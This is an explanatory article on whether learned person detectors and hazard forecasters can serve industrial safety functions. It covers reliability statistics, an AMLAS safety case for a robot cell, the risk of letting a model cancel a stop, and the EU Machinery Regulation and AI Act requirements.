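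A manufacturer cannot yet show that a person detector complies with the ISO/IEC series *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, because the series is unfinished. ISO/IEC registered Part 1 as a project in May 2024. The period for votes and comments on a committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, according to the ISO/IEC listing. Flehmig and colleagues still described the series as under development in October 2026. When finished, the series will be a technical specification, which ranks below a full international standard.

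### The gap between two kinds of engineering

The National Academies attribute much of the difficulty to differences in how machine-learning researchers and safety engineers work. The researchers mostly try to improve a component's average score on shared test data. The engineers start with what the whole system must never do, and they expect to be able to trace and explain each component's behavior.

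The National Academies give one error in a billion as a common baseline for safety-critical systems. The best image classifier they cite has an error rate of 3.0% on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, which is 30 million times that baseline.

That comparison is a poor guide to factories. A person detector has to recognise one kind of object instead of a thousand, and many industrial functions need only SIL 1 or 2. But ImageNet error rates are per photograph, while safety targets are per hour or per event. A detector that examines 20 images a second makes 72,000 decisions an hour. If every wrong decision were dangerous, a limit of one failure in a million hours would allow only one error in 72 billion images.

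The National Academies do not expect better training to close the gap. They recommend building systems that can meet the target even though the learned component cannot, for example by adding radar to a camera. They also want components to report how uncertain they are about each input, so that the system can respond cautiously. In a factory, a robot could slow down whenever its detector reported high uncertainty. This helps only if the reported uncertainty is high when the detector is wrong, but a model's confidence can be high in conditions it was not trained for.

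Another recommendation is to divide the working conditions into scenarios and set an accuracy target for each, with stricter targets where an error would do more harm. A robot cell might have separate targets for someone walking in, someone kneeling behind a pallet and someone reaching over a fence. Poor accuracy for kneeling people could then be seen even if the average was good. The National Academies also recommend that a separate team collect the test data, so that it does not have the same gaps as the training data.

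Engineers can test whether a detector recognises an object as unfamiliar, but only with objects they have thought of. The National Academies conclude that nobody can check before deployment whether these objects are representative of those the system will encounter later.

This problem is most serious on public roads, where almost anything can appear. The National Academies take many of their examples from roads and hospitals, but they acknowledge that an industrial robot's environment may be fairly predictable. A factory can make it more predictable, for example by fixing the lighting, painting the floor one colour and requiring everyone to wear the same vest. An ordinary light meter can then check whether the lighting still matches the test conditions, without another learned model.

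This account describes what was known at the end of 2024. Newer models may be more accurate, but the statistical argument does not depend on the year. Although a better model fails less often, engineers still need the same number of failure-free hours to demonstrate this.

### One claim followed through a safety case

No single test can show whether a learned model can be trusted with a safety function, so engineers combine different kinds of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. They start with a claim about the whole system and break it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly.

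AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York, builds a safety case for a learned component in six stages. Suppose a locked gate keeps people out of a robot cell, and a camera with a learned detector has to stop the arm if someone gets in anyway. The owner expects someone to get in less than once a year. The safety case's top claim is that the arm will stop before it reaches the person.

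| AMLAS stage | Claim in the example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The arm stops in time if the detector spots the person within 0.2 seconds | Hazard analysis and measured stopping times |
| Requirements | Missing no more than one entry in 1,000 is safe enough | The tolerable risk and the expected number of entries |
| Data | The images cover the people, postures, clothing and lighting that the cell will have | A list of these conditions, with the number of images for each |
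| Learning | The chosen model meets the requirement on the developers' own test data | Training records and comparisons with other models |
| Verification | The finished model meets the requirement on data that the developers have not used | Staged entries run by a separate team |
| Deployment | The detector works as well in the cell as it did in the tests | Tests with the installed camera, computer and robot |

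The argument can easily go wrong at the requirements stage. The detector examines 20 images a second, so it has four images in which to spot the person. Suppose it misses people in 10% of images. If these misses are independent, it will miss all four images only once in 10,000 entries, a tenth of the failure rate that the requirement allows. But the detector may instead miss one person in ten in all four images, because their orange overalls are the same colour as the robot. It then fails in one entry out of ten, even though its score per image is still 90%.

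The developers therefore have to state the requirement per entry and test it the same way. About 3,000 staged entries without a miss would support the claim, if they involved enough different people and clothes to count as independent. If the developers reported only accuracy per image, a reviewer could see from the structure of the case that the evidence did not support the claim above it.

Evidence for the data stage is usually the weakest. The list of conditions that the data must cover may include people who stand, kneel and crouch but leave out someone who has collapsed on the floor. The model could then pass every test without being tested on a collapsed person, and the safety case would look complete. The National Academies identify a gap in current research on better tools for specifying what data a learned component needs.

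A safety case can also mislead because the people who write it usually want to sell or use the system, so they look for evidence that supports their claims. A long, tidy document may persuade a reviewer who has no time to look for what is missing. The method is still worth using because it makes engineers write down their assumptions. For example, if the plant later buys blue overalls, someone can check whether the tests included them.

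### Should the model be allowed to cancel a stop?

Weak evidence of reliability is a good reason to keep learned models out of safety functions. ISO/IEC notes that some functional safety standards explicitly forbid AI. A simpler device, such as a light curtain, can often do the job. Replacing it with a camera and a neural network would make the protection harder to verify, even if the new system worked better on most days.

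The opposing argument is that conventional sensors cannot detect some hazards. A light curtain at the entrance to a cell cannot detect someone who is already inside. In the second of the two Goseong accidents, at a food factory in September 2026, staff restarted a palletising machine without noticing that a man was still in it. A floor-level laser scanner might have detected him, but pallets can block its view. Hydrogen sensors measure only the current concentration. A detailed physical simulation can predict how a leak will spread, but it takes hours, whereas the learned system that Flehmig and colleagues describe takes only seconds.

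That forecast is not yet accurate enough to rely on. Its average error for the hydrogen concentration was about 0.018. If this is a fraction of the air's volume, the error is 1.8 percentage points, nearly half of the 4% at which hydrogen can burn. Flehmig and colleagues also trained and tested the system on releases in an open-ended channel, because they knew of no open data from the spaces on ships where it would be used.

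An imperfect detector can still be useful if it adds to existing safeguards without weakening them. Suppose staff restart a machine with someone inside its cell once in every 1,000 restarts. A camera that spots 95% of these people and blocks the restart would reduce this to one in 20,000. But if staff come to rely on the camera and check the cell less carefully, they may leave someone inside once in every 50 restarts. The machine would then start with someone inside once in 1,000 restarts, as often as it did without the camera.

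The risk is much greater if the model can cancel a stop. Some plant operators want a camera to recognise pallets so that they can pass through the light curtain without triggering a stop. If the model then mistakes a person for a pallet, it switches off a protection that would have worked. The National Academies warn of a similar error, in which a factory robot mistakes a worker for an object it should move.

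A learned detector that can only request an additional stop is much easier to justify than one that can prevent a stop, because the other protections remain if it misses a hazard. It still needs testing, since false alarms may tempt staff to switch it off and some plants cannot stop suddenly without danger.

A model that replaces a conventional protection or can override it must meet the full reliability target on its own. If the plant seldom needs the function and the target is one failure in 100 or even 1,000 uses, a few thousand varied tests in a tightly controlled area could provide reasonable evidence. For a function in constant use at SIL 2 or above, most companies cannot realistically test for the required number of failure-free hours, particularly if they retrain the model often.

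### What the law requires

The EU's Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive that does not mention machine learning. Under the new regulation, manufacturers cannot by themselves certify a safety component whose behaviour evolves, fully or partly, through machine learning. An independent organisation, known as a notified body, must assess the component before it goes on sale. If a learned safety system is built into a machine, the notified body must assess only that system.

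The regulation also prohibits a control system that evolves from making the machine act outside its defined task and movement space. It must be possible to correct the machine at all times. Software that performs a safety function must allow data on its safety-related decisions to be recorded, and these data must remain available for a year.

*Converging Safety and Security* (Beuster, Doebbert and Scholl, 2026) explains that the Machinery Regulation also requires that connections to other devices do not create hazards. This requirement matters for a model that its supplier can update remotely.

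The regulation is less clear about a model that stops learning before it leaves the factory. Such a model came from machine learning but its behaviour no longer evolves, so a manufacturer might argue that it does not need a notified body. That would be odd, because a fixed model has nearly the same statistical problems as one that keeps learning. TR 5469 accepts continued learning only where it cannot affect safety, whereas the regulation allows a manufacturer to submit an evolving safety component for assessment.

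The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product such as a machine and the law on that product requires an independent assessment. The system's provider must manage risks, control the quality of the training data, keep logs and allow for human oversight. In 2026 the Digital Omnibus amended the Act and postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. A machine builder therefore cannot rely on the 2024 text for which duties apply or when.

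The United States has no comparable federal requirement for learned safety components in ordinary factory machines. Its workplace safety rules mainly require the employer to guard the machine and protect the workers, whatever technology the guard uses. Manufacturers can follow voluntary standards, but no notified body has to approve a learned detector before a factory installs it, so an American employer may have to judge evidence that a specialist organisation would have examined first in the EU. The National Academies conclude that guidance has improved but that safety-critical uses of machine learning still need new standards, regulations and testing methods.
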